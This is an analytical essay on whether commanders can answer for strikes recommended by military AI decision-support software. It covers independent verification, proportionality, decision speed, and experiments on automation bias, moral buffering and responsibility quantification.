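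The informant's handler can question him, as the major could have questioned a scout, and might learn that he never went into the barn or that he owes the farmer money. By contrast, a system can list the features that raised a man's score but may have no information about why he made the calls. If he had lent his phone to a cousin, questioning the software would not reveal it.

An informant who invents the mortar to settle a feud bears much of the responsibility for the deaths, and the colonel may have a good excuse. When a model makes a mistake, there may be no liar to blame.

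A model's errors also spread more widely than an informant's. The informant's grudge affects his reports about one farmer, but if a model treats frequent changes of phone as a sign of membership, it will make the same mistake about every market trader who often changes phones, wherever the army uses the model. Each officer may see only two or three of these cases, too few to notice a pattern. An enemy can mislead both informants and models, but according to the ICRC's study, deliberate attacks on machine learning often cause errors that operators cannot detect.

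On the other hand, engineers can count a model's mistakes on many cases where the answer is already known. Informants can't be tested this way, so an army may know more about the accuracy of its software than about that of its informants. Human reports also lose detail as they move up the chain of command. By the time a colonel reads "mortar in barn, reliable source", the informant may be unreachable and his handler may have gone home. The colonel then has hardly better grounds for believing the report than she would have for believing a model's score.

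So the comparison shows that commanders have sometimes had poor grounds for relying on people, not that reliance on software is always acceptable. Step 1 is reasonable if "own grounds" means reasons specific to this target that the commander understands and a board could examine. She can get them from an analyst, from software or from her own observation. It is not enough that a reliable source reported the target or that it was on the list.

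### Why the check has to be independent

A second source can make target identification much more reliable. In the major's town, the software labels an average of 1.7 real tanks and 4.5 excavators as tanks, so only about 27% of its "tanks" are real. Suppose a scout with binoculars looks at each of these vehicles. He recognises 90% of tanks but also mistakes 10% of excavators for tanks. On average he will confirm 1.53 of the tanks and 0.45 of the excavators, so about 77% of the vehicles that he and the software both call tanks will be tanks. If a second, equally good scout looks from another hill and agrees, the figure rises to about 97%.

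Running the same software on the same image again leaves the figure at 27%, however often the answer is "tank".

The calculation assumes that the scouts' mistakes are independent of the software's. If dust hides the excavator's arm from everyone, three reports of a tank are little better evidence than one. The assumption also fails if the scouts see the software's label before they look. Even an independent check doesn't make anyone certain, but a commander can answer for a mistake that got past two good scouts, because she can explain why she believed them.

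### Can a tested error rate replace the check?

People rely on instruments without checking every reading, as pilots do with altimeters. Simpson makes a similar comparison with medicine. If software diagnosed patients better than doctors did, a doctor would need to confirm that the software suited the context and then adopt its advice. If this is right, a commander needs good test results rather than separate evidence about each target.

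Test results can justify choosing one system over another, or over human staff who make more mistakes. But an error rate does not show which recommendations are wrong. If 950 of 1,000 recommended targets are genuine, an army that attacks them all will attack 50 wrong ones. The 95% figure gives an officer the same reason to attack each of the 50 as each of the 950. If new photographs would identify many of the 50, she can't cite the figure as an excuse for not ordering the photographs.

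When no further check is possible, she has to decide whether 95% is enough. Klonowska, a researcher who spoke at the conference session that Woodcock summarises, asked what accuracy should be compared with, and whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. One important difference is that an attacker whose bomb kills a fighter and his neighbour may be able to point to a military advantage that outweighed the neighbour's death, whereas killing a man whom the software mistook for a fighter brings no advantage. Simpson, who tolerates some accidents if the risk is as low as technology allows, adds that autonomous weapons must also put civilians at less risk than an army without them would, so an army may not make its own soldiers safer by endangering civilians.

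The altimeter comparison is also weak because a targeting system, unlike an altimeter, faces an enemy who tries to deceive it. Simpson himself notes that no training exercise can reproduce the real enemy, who keeps adapting. A system that recognised 95% of rocket launchers in March may do much worse in April if the enemy has started hiding them in delivery vans.

Some error rates are also much harder to measure than others. Testers can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it is a tank. To test a system that identifies members of an armed group, they may have only analysts' earlier judgements to compare it with, so the test measures how often the software agrees with the analysts, including when the analysts were wrong. Reliable error rates are therefore harder to obtain for the man with the suspicious phone records, about whom an officer has little other information, than for a tank, which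 she can often check by looking.

### Proportionality has no answer key

Suppose a man who repairs rockets lives in the house, perhaps with his family. Software can estimate how many people are inside and how far the blast will reach, and investigators may later find out whether these estimates were right. But they can't check in the same way whether three expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the repairs.

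Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that no fixed formula can determine whether an attack is proportionate, because a commander must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, two unlike things, in a particular context. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available at the time, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. Engineers could train a model on 10,000 past decisions, but its output would show only what earlier commanders tended to approve. If those commanders had accepted civilian deaths too readily, a model that matched their decisions every time would repeat their error.

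Some armies already use numbers in these decisions. Dorsey describes the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a limit on expected civilian deaths below which a strike may not need approval from a higher level. If the limit is five, a strike expected to kill three children to stop a man who repairs one rocket a month would fall below it, yet could be grossly excessive. A strike expected to kill seven civilians might be proportionate if it stopped an imminent attack on a crowded town, even though it would exceed the limit. The limit determines who must approve a strike, but a busy commander may treat it as a test of whether the strike is lawful.

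Estimates can also distort the commander's judgement through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. If the software estimates that there are three civilians in the house and a neighbour then reports that a family of six has moved in, the commander should raise the estimate to nine, but she may raise it only to five.

A commander can answer for a proportionality decision even though there is nothing to check it against (step 2). If that ruled out accountability, nobody could have answered for such a decision before commanders had software either. People answer for value judgements by giving reasons. A board can ask the commander why the repairs mattered so much and why she did not wait until the children had left for school, and she can give her own reasons, good or bad.

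The independent check should cover the facts she weighs, such as how many people are in the house and what the man does there. Without good evidence about these, she may reason carefully from wrong information. She also has to do the weighing herself. Van Diggelen, a researcher on the same panel as Klonowska, thought that a system could calculate safety or the chance of success but should leave the trade-off between them to a person. If she approves the strike because the screen displays "proportionate", she has no reasons of her own to give the board.

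### A clear display is not a clear scene

Software can make a difficult case look easy. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, sketches several displays, including one for a submarine crew whose software cannot clearly classify a boat as military or civilian. The screen warns the crew that the classification is uncertain and highlights the parts of the image that led to each label. The crew can then see that the boat is a fishing boat and that the software wrongly treated its harpoon as a sign of a military vessel.

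Another sketch shows a chat-style assistant that helps the operator find an "eligible target" and takes the rules of engagement into account implicitly. Its output is easier to read than a set of highlighted images, but an operator who sees only the proposal cannot tell which rules the software applied, or to what facts. The fishing boat's display, by contrast, lets the crew see a difficulty that a single label presented as certain would have hidden.

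Merging steps, which the ICRC's study warns about, can hide difficulties in the same way. Suppose one program finds a vehicle, another matches it to a suspect's phone and a third estimates that nobody else is nearby. The operator sees a red square and the word "recommended", and would see the same display if the phone match were wrong.

A useful test is whether the operator would have seen something different if the target had been unlawful. If the tank in the desert had been a bus, the video would have shown a bus. But if the man with the suspicious phone records had been a baker who delivered bread to a barracks, he might have made the same calls and received the same label. The operator would need evidence that distinguishes bakers from fighters, which a more precise label would not provide.

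### Decisions that take seconds

Step 4 ends with the claim that nobody can answer for a decision made in seconds. *Meaningful human command* (2023) offers a reply, although it concerns autonomous weapons. It proposes "advance control directives", plans that commanders work out before deployment, while they can still think calmly about the fatigue, complexity and speed they expect.

The idea also works for some decision support. Suppose that on Monday a commander allows her staff to approve attacks only on tanks, only east of a dry riverbed, and only until Thursday noon. Drones have shown that nobody lives there, and she has confirmed that no friendly tanks will cross. On Wednesday the software labels a vehicle as a tank, and a lieutenant looks at the video and approves the attack in eight seconds. The commander had the time to think that he lacked, and she can explain why her limits made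 a quick approval reasonable.

She could not write such a plan for the house, because nobody knows on Monday who will visit on Wednesday. Planning ahead works when the plan rules out most of the facts that would need fresh thought. Similarly, Simpson's operator can't answer for each of the 1,000 shots, but if the targets are drones with nobody aboard, the captain may be able to explain why it was safe to fire at everything within 500 metres. That explanation would be much weaker near a busy harbour.

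Short deadlines are sometimes avoidable. The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is incoming, but the army usually sets it when the target is a building in a database. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, discusses strikes that commanders must decide in under 90 seconds on an AI's recommendation, and notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for judging them. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and its adviser Neil Davison suggested asking whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit.

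Step 5 is therefore too strict. A commander can answer for attacks in complicated situations if she or her staff had time to check the facts that mattered and she weighed them herself. Many attacks on fixed sites and some on houses meet this condition, but few attacks on men whom software has picked out by their phone records do. If an officer had 90 seconds to approve a strike on a building that could have been attacked days later, the board should also question whoever set the deadline.

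## What do experiments show about people who fire on a machine's advice?

Officers may approve a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when they have the time and evidence to do so, or they may distrust the software so much that they ignore it when it is right. Most of the debate about responsibility assumes that the first mistake is more common. Researchers have started to test this assumption by asking cadets, officers and civilians to decide on a screen whether to shoot. Some followed random advice, and others almost entirely ignored the machine's advice.

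### Eighty-one cadets and a remote-controlled gun

In August and September 2024, a team from the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran two rounds of a shooting experiment with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe it in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. When a stranger appeared on the video, the cadet could shoot by moving a crosshair with a mouse and clicking, or let the video run to its end. The orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

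Actors played the strangers. In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera, comes out of a cabin and approaches a member of the team. In the other, a man or a woman walks past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks objects in video. A third of the 24 clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. Each cadet saw 12 clips in random order. A response counted as correct if the cadet shot a stranger who produced a rifle or a gun, or held fire on one who produced a camera or a phone.

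In the first round, the labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 54 cadets. The team suspected that the footage was too clear for the cadets to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it and repeated the test with 27 new cadets. The labels still had no significant effect. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label | All clips |
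|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 69.4% |

The paper presents the figures for each kind of label as results for the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they almost certainly cover both series, because they average to the rates for all clips. With blurred footage, the cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

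After each clip, the cadets said whether they felt they had made the right decision. Large majorities said yes, even when they were wrong. They made more mistakes in the blurred round than in the clear one, but were more confident.

With clear footage, about half of the participants said that a correct label had made no difference to them. With blurred footage, 38% said that a correct label had helped and 45% said that an incorrect one had hurt. Many participants therefore reported an influence that did not show up in their shooting.

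### Why the labels may have had no effect

The researchers told the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues, writing about the same experiments, think this warning may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.

Disregarding the labels was sensible, because half of them were wrong. A label that sorts people into armed and unarmed carries no information if it is right only half the time. No army would knowingly buy such a system. The team suggests setting the accuracy at 80% in future experiments. Until someone does this, the results show that cadets can disregard useless labels, but we can learn much less from them about officers whose software is right 19 times out of 20.

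The clips lasted about 20 seconds, which some cadets found too long, so nobody had to rely on a label to save time. The same actors kept reappearing, and the enemies' behavior was obviously hostile. The session took about 20 minutes, too short for the fatigue of a night shift to build up.

A finding of "no significant effect" also doesn't show that there was no effect. The first round produced about 216 decisions for each kind of label. If we treat these decisions as independent, the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels is about 8 percentage points. In the second round it is about 12 points. The second round could therefore easily have missed an effect that changed one decision in ten, which would matter to an army that attacks hundreds of targets a day.

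### The camera

Both series of clips look like simple engagements, with the stranger in plain view and time to look at him. The cadets made few mistakes in the gun-and-phone series, but in the other series 38.9% of their decisions were wrong with clear footage and 51.0% with blurred footage.

Most of the difference came from the camera. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision in clear footage at about 94% if he is carrying a rifle and 32% if he is carrying a camera. In blurred footage, the figures are 87% for the rifle and 20% for the camera. The team had deliberately picked an oddly shaped camera because soldiers come across unfamiliar objects in war. With a correct label, the estimate for the camera in clear footage rises only to about 35%. But the model assumes that labels work equally well for every object,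 so it could have missed a benefit specific to the camera.

With clear footage, it appears that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of their shots were aimed at someone who was armed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead write that the cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, and conclude that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. That interpretation can't be right. Half the clips show an armed person, so the two figures would average 82.5%, but the cadets were right in 77.6% of all clips. According to its caption, the chart also sorts the results by what the participants decided, not by what they should have decided.

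To check the paper's reading against the regression results, this table compares the success rates that follow from each.

| | Armed people | Unarmed people | All clips | Reported rate for all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, if the cadets were reluctant to shoot | 68.9% | 96.1% | 82.5% | 77.6% |
| Clear, from the regression | 94% | 61% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Blurred, if the cadets were reluctant to shoot | 62.8% | 86.0% | 74.4% | 69.4% |
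| Blurred, from the regression | 89% | 49% | 69.4% | 69.4% |

The caption's reading is therefore right, or very nearly so. The regression implies that with clear footage about 71% of shots and 91% of decisions to hold fire were correct. These figures are close to the printed ones but don't match them. The reading in the text gets the direction of the error wrong, because the cadets' typical mistake was to shoot too readily. They shot about 39% of the unarmed people in the clear clips and about half of those in the blurred clips, and most of the unarmed people they shot were holding the camera.

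This matters for the argument that people can answer only for simple engagements, those in which they can establish from their own evidence that the target is lawful. The cadets who shot the man with the camera felt sure the target was lawful without having established it. They could have told a board of inquiry that they saw a weapon, and the board might have excused the mistake because most of their fellow cadets made it too. Still, to find out which engagements are simple, an army has to measure how often its gunners are wrong rather than ask how confident they feel.

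### People who gave way to a robot

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into *errors of commission*, where someone acts on wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, where someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who shells an excavator because the software labels it a tank makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she shells a real tank beside an occupied clinic and never looks for the clinic because her screen doesn't mark one.

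*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports many errors of commission. In the first experiment, 135 people carried out a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which one it had carried. A talking humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

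When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, which is not much better than chance. They seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were less willing to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse.

Those who gave way to the robot had been much less sure of their own answer, rating their confidence at 49% on average, compared with 66% among those who stuck to theirs. They took over the robot's answer without really believing it, as their confidence afterwards was no higher, at 48%. In a real war, anyone with that much doubt about whether a person was a civilian would have to presume that he was, and hold fire.

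The participants had no way to check the advice, because the symbol was gone, the picture did not show what it had been, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. The Australian cadets, by contrast, could keep looking at the stranger until the clip ended.

Holbrook's participants may also have been reasonable. The robot told them that it was fallible but was programmed to process imagery, so participants who were only half sure had some reason to listen to it, since it might have seen the image more clearly. We can call this "overtrust" because we know that the robot's advice was random. If a soldier deferred to a real system in the same way, a board should also ask who told him that its advice was worth considering.

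### Is it the machine or the advice?

Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred to a person just as readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) made this comparison in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random. The survey described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in training.

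Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They listened most to the human when advisers had been extensively tested, but more to the AI when advisers were still in training. Perhaps they expected even a partly trained algorithm to do better than a partly trained analyst. They also relied on advice more in the harder rounds and when they doubted their own ability. When the adviser was an AI, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25% of cases, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

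People with a middling amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, against 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. A short course on AI might therefore make officers rely on it more.

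The effect is modest, though, and the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. They therefore measure reliance on the advice, which is only sometimes a bias. On average, the participants had got barely half of the practice aircraft right, so many of them had little skill of their own to rely on.

Military cadets also seem to respond to human and machine advisers in much the same way. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, gave cadets a dilemma in which the best overall outcome conflicted with protecting civilians. About half moved towards the best overall outcome after an adviser recommended it, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. Most of those who had moved changed their minds again after hearing the opposite recommendation, often returning to their original position. Some apparent automation bias may therefore just be the ordinary effect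 of hearing advice.

### Cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. Their main test used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the shapes of wings and tails.

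The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures understate how often wrong advice swayed people, because the totals also include trials in which the AI was right. The paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the advice was wrong. The cadets still gave way far less often than Holbrook's participants, probably in part because a second look at the aircraft could show them that the AI was wrong.

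Kahn and colleagues also looked for *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer was right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

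The researchers suggest that the cadets did better than the public because of their West Point training, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77% correctly during practice compared with the public's 52%, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

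The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in training. Whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is a good habit if the army's statements about testing are true. In the experiment the descriptions were worthless, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of them. A real officer who relied on a false test report would have followed her training, and much of the blame would belong to whoever wrote the report.

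### Feeling less responsible

Researchers in two Belgian experiments asked military participants how responsible they felt. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In the morally hard ones, attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

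The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It also fell from 73.3 to 70.8 when participants had only 4 seconds. Both differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. The researchers had also predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI, but their results do not show this. They report that only the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked.

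*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a related experiment in which the AI's advice had a stronger influence, changing cadets' decisions in the morally hard scenarios. The cadets again said they felt less responsible, but an indirect measure of their sense of having caused the outcome went up. If the two measures can move in opposite directions, people's answers to a questionnaire about responsibility may reflect what they think they ought to say, or how they think blame should be divided, as well as what they feel.

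Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a brain-imaging experiment with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, in which orders from a human also weakened the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. Armies have always had to hold people responsible even when they felt that someone else had made the decision.

Feeling less responsible does not make anyone less responsible. A driver who feels blameless because his satnav sent him the wrong way down a one-way street is still at fault if he saw the sign. But the feeling may affect what people do next. An officer who sees a strike as the system's decision may feel less need to spend the last minute before it checking the video.

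### Moral buffering

*Moral buffering* is the idea that people use a machine to protect themselves from guilt. Dobos and colleagues, who take the term from the engineer Mary Cummings, describe it as a motive for over-reliance. An operator who kills a child after following the system can tell himself that the decision belonged partly to the software and partly to the people who bought it, which he couldn't do if he had relied on his own judgement. He may not be aware that this is why he follows the system. Automation bias, by contrast, can come from mental laziness rather than a wish to avoid guilt.

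The Belgian ratings support one part of this idea, since people who received AI advice felt somewhat less responsible. They don't show that anyone followed the advice to feel less responsible.

The best evidence that people use machines to shift responsibility comes from civilians. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less. People were more likely to involve the AI if they thought it bore more responsibility. So were people who normally cared more about others, presumably because selfishness would have troubled them more. Scientific American reported on research in *Nature*, with thousands of participants, which found that people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI, especially if they could give it vague instructions instead of telling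 it to cheat.

These people gained something by using the machine, and they handed over some or all of the decision. The officer who approves a strike usually gains no money from it, and still has to press the button. She might gain peace of mind, which is harder to measure. Some of Holbrook's results suggest another explanation for over-reliance. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, so many probably changed their minds because they thought it knew better. The Australian cadets, who ignored the labels, showed no sign of buffering, but they had little to feel guilty about, since they were shooting at actors in a video. The Australian team recommends raising the stakes in future experiments to see whether participants shift the blame.

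Devitt warns that working with these systems could leave some people detached and make others feel too responsible for what a large system does. If that is right, an average rating of 69 could combine very low ratings from some officers with very high ratings from others.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor introduced the term *moral deskilling* for a slower process. Vallor argues that judging what is right in a difficult situation is a skill, and that people lose skills they don't practise. An officer who spends five years approving a system's proportionality estimates may become worse at noticing what the estimates leave out, such as a funeral that will fill a quiet street at noon. The officer would then have to rely on the system, because her own judgement would no longer be any better.

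Nobody has shown that this happens to soldiers. The experiments described here lasted between a few minutes and perhaps an hour, so they could not have detected a change that takes years. The Australian team compares the change to muscles wasting away without exercise, which makes the idea plausible but isn't evidence. A proper test would compare how officers who had worked with the software for a year or more and officers who hadn't handle hard cases without any software.

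The opposite is possible too. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that, according to some researchers, new technology makes operators more aware of the ethical side of war, enough that it can increase their risk of *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something they believe is wrong. A drone operator who watches a family for a week before a strike may think about them more than an artillery officer thought about the people he shelled. Whether the operator gets better or worse at moral judgement probably depends on whether he makes the hard decisions himself or only confirms them.

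Deskilling would make it harder to know whom to blame. An officer who has relied on a machine's estimates for five years might be unable to see what is wrong with one of them, but she did not choose to lose that ability. We would have to trace the failure back to an earlier choice, as we do when we blame a drunk driver for drinking, and here it would mostly be the army's choice to give her no practice.

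### What decides between over-reliance and disregard

The most important factor seems to be whether people can see for themselves what they are judging. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's advice only with a fading memory, and they deferred to the robot in most cases. The Australian cadets could see the stranger in front of them and the West Point cadets could see the aircraft, and both groups mostly kept to their own view.

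People are also more likely to follow a machine's advice when they doubt their own answer than when they feel sure of it. This would work well if confidence were a good guide to accuracy, but the man with the camera shows that it may not be. Rejecting correct advice can kill people too. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

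Trust also depends on whether people have seen the machine make mistakes. The Australian cadets saw the labels fail within minutes and stopped trusting them, whereas Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot was right. Real systems are likely to be much more accurate than those in the experiments, so officers would get little practice at catching the software's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

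Time pressure probably makes people rely more on the machine's advice, but the evidence is mixed. Salatino and colleagues found no such effect on attacks. However, they cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions were worse at spotting wrong advice when they had 12 seconds rather than 25.

If these factors work the same way in war, people are most likely to rely too much on a machine's advice when it identifies a target from data that nobody can see. An officer who receives a man's name and a score based on his phone records is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. She has nothing to look at, and she may never find out whether the men she approved as targets were fighters. People are more likely to disregard the advice when the target is in plain view, though a label could still help a gunner who is sure that he is looking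 at a rifle.

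## What are the systems worth if people can answer only for the easy cases?

An officer who sees a tank on clear video can answer for attacking it, but she could probably have recognised it without software. If software picks out a man from a million phone records, she could never have found him herself, and she has little chance of checking whether he is a fighter. An army that wants its officers to answer for their attacks would therefore have to limit the software to targets they can check, where they may hardly need its advice.

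An article in War on the Rocks states the second half of the dilemma, calling the idea of meaningful human oversight problematic in many cases because AI is doing things "precisely because humans cannot". If the dilemma held in every case, armies would have to choose between software that adds little and attacks that nobody can answer for.

### Two advisers

Suppose the major has to sort vehicles into tanks and excavators. Half of them are tanks, and she considers attacking an excavator and missing a tank equally bad. The software correctly identifies 90% of each kind, and the major, using only her own eyes, correctly identifies 70%. They use different evidence, so their mistakes are independent.

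If the software and the major both identify the vehicle as a tank, the odds that it is one are (90/10) × (70/30), or 21 to 1. If the software identifies a tank and she identifies an excavator, the odds are (90/10) × (30/70), or about 3.9 to 1, so it is still probably a tank. In the opposite disagreement, it is probably an excavator, by the same odds. The best rule is therefore to follow the software every time, in which case the major's own judgment would never change the decision.

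Now suppose the major is right 95% of the time. When the software's answer is "tank" and hers is "excavator", the odds of a tank are (90/10) × (5/95), or about 0.5 to 1. Her answer should be followed whenever the two disagree, so the army has wasted its money on the software.

So if the major and the software each answer only yes or no, the better adviser makes the other redundant. If the software is better, the major adds no more than Simpson's operator does by holding down her button.

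### How both can contribute

People are usually surer of some answers than of others. Suppose the major sees 40% of the vehicles clearly and is right about 97% of those. The rest stand behind trees or in dust, and she is right about only 52% of them, barely better than guessing. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. But if she overrules the software only when she has a clear view, the share of mistakes falls from 10% to 7.2%.

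This works only if she can tell when her view is good enough, but the Australian cadets were often sure when they were wrong. It also helps if the software gives more than a bare label. Khachatryan wants systems to express their confidence in a way that commanders can understand and question. A score of 55% would give the major reason to look harder at a vehicle, provided the score was roughly accurate for the place where she was using the software.

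Another solution is to attack only if the software and the major both answer "tank". The software mislabels 10% of the excavators as tanks, and the major makes the same mistake with 30% of those, so they would attack only 3% of the excavators. But they would also miss 37% of the tanks, whereas the software alone would miss 10%.

Out of 100 excavators and 100 tanks, this rule spares seven more excavators and lets 27 more tanks escape. It is worth having if attacking an excavator is at least 3.9 times as bad as missing a tank. Most people would probably put the ratio higher when the excavator has a driver and the tank is parked, but perhaps not when the tank is about to shell a town. If only one vehicle in five is a tank, the rule is just barely worth having even when both mistakes are equally bad, because there are four times as many excavators as tanks.

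The rule also gives the major her own grounds for each attack, which she can explain to a board of inquiry. No attack happens unless she has recognised a tank herself, even though the software is better at recognising them. But if she sees the software's label first and lets it sway her, the 3% will rise back towards 10%.

Software can also narrow the options and leave the choice to a person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting wildfires. With the software's help, they did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI by itself, even though the AI was much better at the game than they were. In a military headquarters, though, the software might remove the option of waiting until children have left the target area. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), who studied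 decision support that restricts what a human overseer can do, warn that wrong recommendations might undermine the moral responsibility that oversight was meant to secure.

### How much of the decision is hers?

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure what the person adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that the system does not account for. Imagine someone who sees every answer the software gives and tries to predict each decision to attack. If that person always predicts correctly, the officer has added nothing. For a system that gives yes-or-no answers, the formula is:

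Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, either an attack or no attack, and Y is the system's answer. The *entropy* of the outcome, H(Z), measures how uncertain it is and equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible outcomes. H(Z) is 1 bit if an attack is as likely as not, and about 0.08 bits if an attack happens 1% of the time. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the system's answer.

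Under the rule that both must agree, the major attacks 33% of all vehicles, so H(Z) is about 0.915 bits. When the software's answer is "excavator", she never attacks, so no uncertainty remains. When it is "tank", which happens half the time, she attacks in 66% of cases, which leaves 0.925 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.462 bits, and dividing that by 0.915 gives her a share of about 51%.

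The table applies the formula to four rules, with software that is right 90% of the time and a major who is right 70% of the time.

| Rule | Excavators attacked | Tanks missed | The major's causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Follow the major when she has a clear view, otherwise the software | 7.2% | 7.2% | 28% |
| Attack only if both agree | 3% | 37% | 51% |
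| Always follow the major | 30% | 30% | 92% |

Her share is largest when she ignores the software and attacks three times as many excavators as it would have. An army could also increase its officers' shares by giving them bad software. A large share is therefore not worth having for its own sake.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that finds and classifies targets but needs a human decision before it fires. They rate the person and the machine by *detection sensitivity*, which is how far apart targets and non-targets look to each on average, in standard deviations. If the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, a rational person's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. They conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the person may have the duty to decide but little influence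 on the result.

In this model it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, but the arrangement does seem to affect how real people act. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) found, in an experiment with 400 participants, that people contributed less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. A person's contribution can also change during a shift. Saad and Meyer's earlier model, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (2023), allows for changes such as fatigue, which can create what they call a "Responsibility Cliff".

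### Sorting rectangles

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. In the experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged whether each rectangle on a screen was an intact item, which tended to be short, or a defective one, which tended to be long. A red or green square showed a classification system's answer. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The lengths were harder to tell apart for half the students than for the other half.

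| | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart, weaker system | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart, better system | 12% | 46% |
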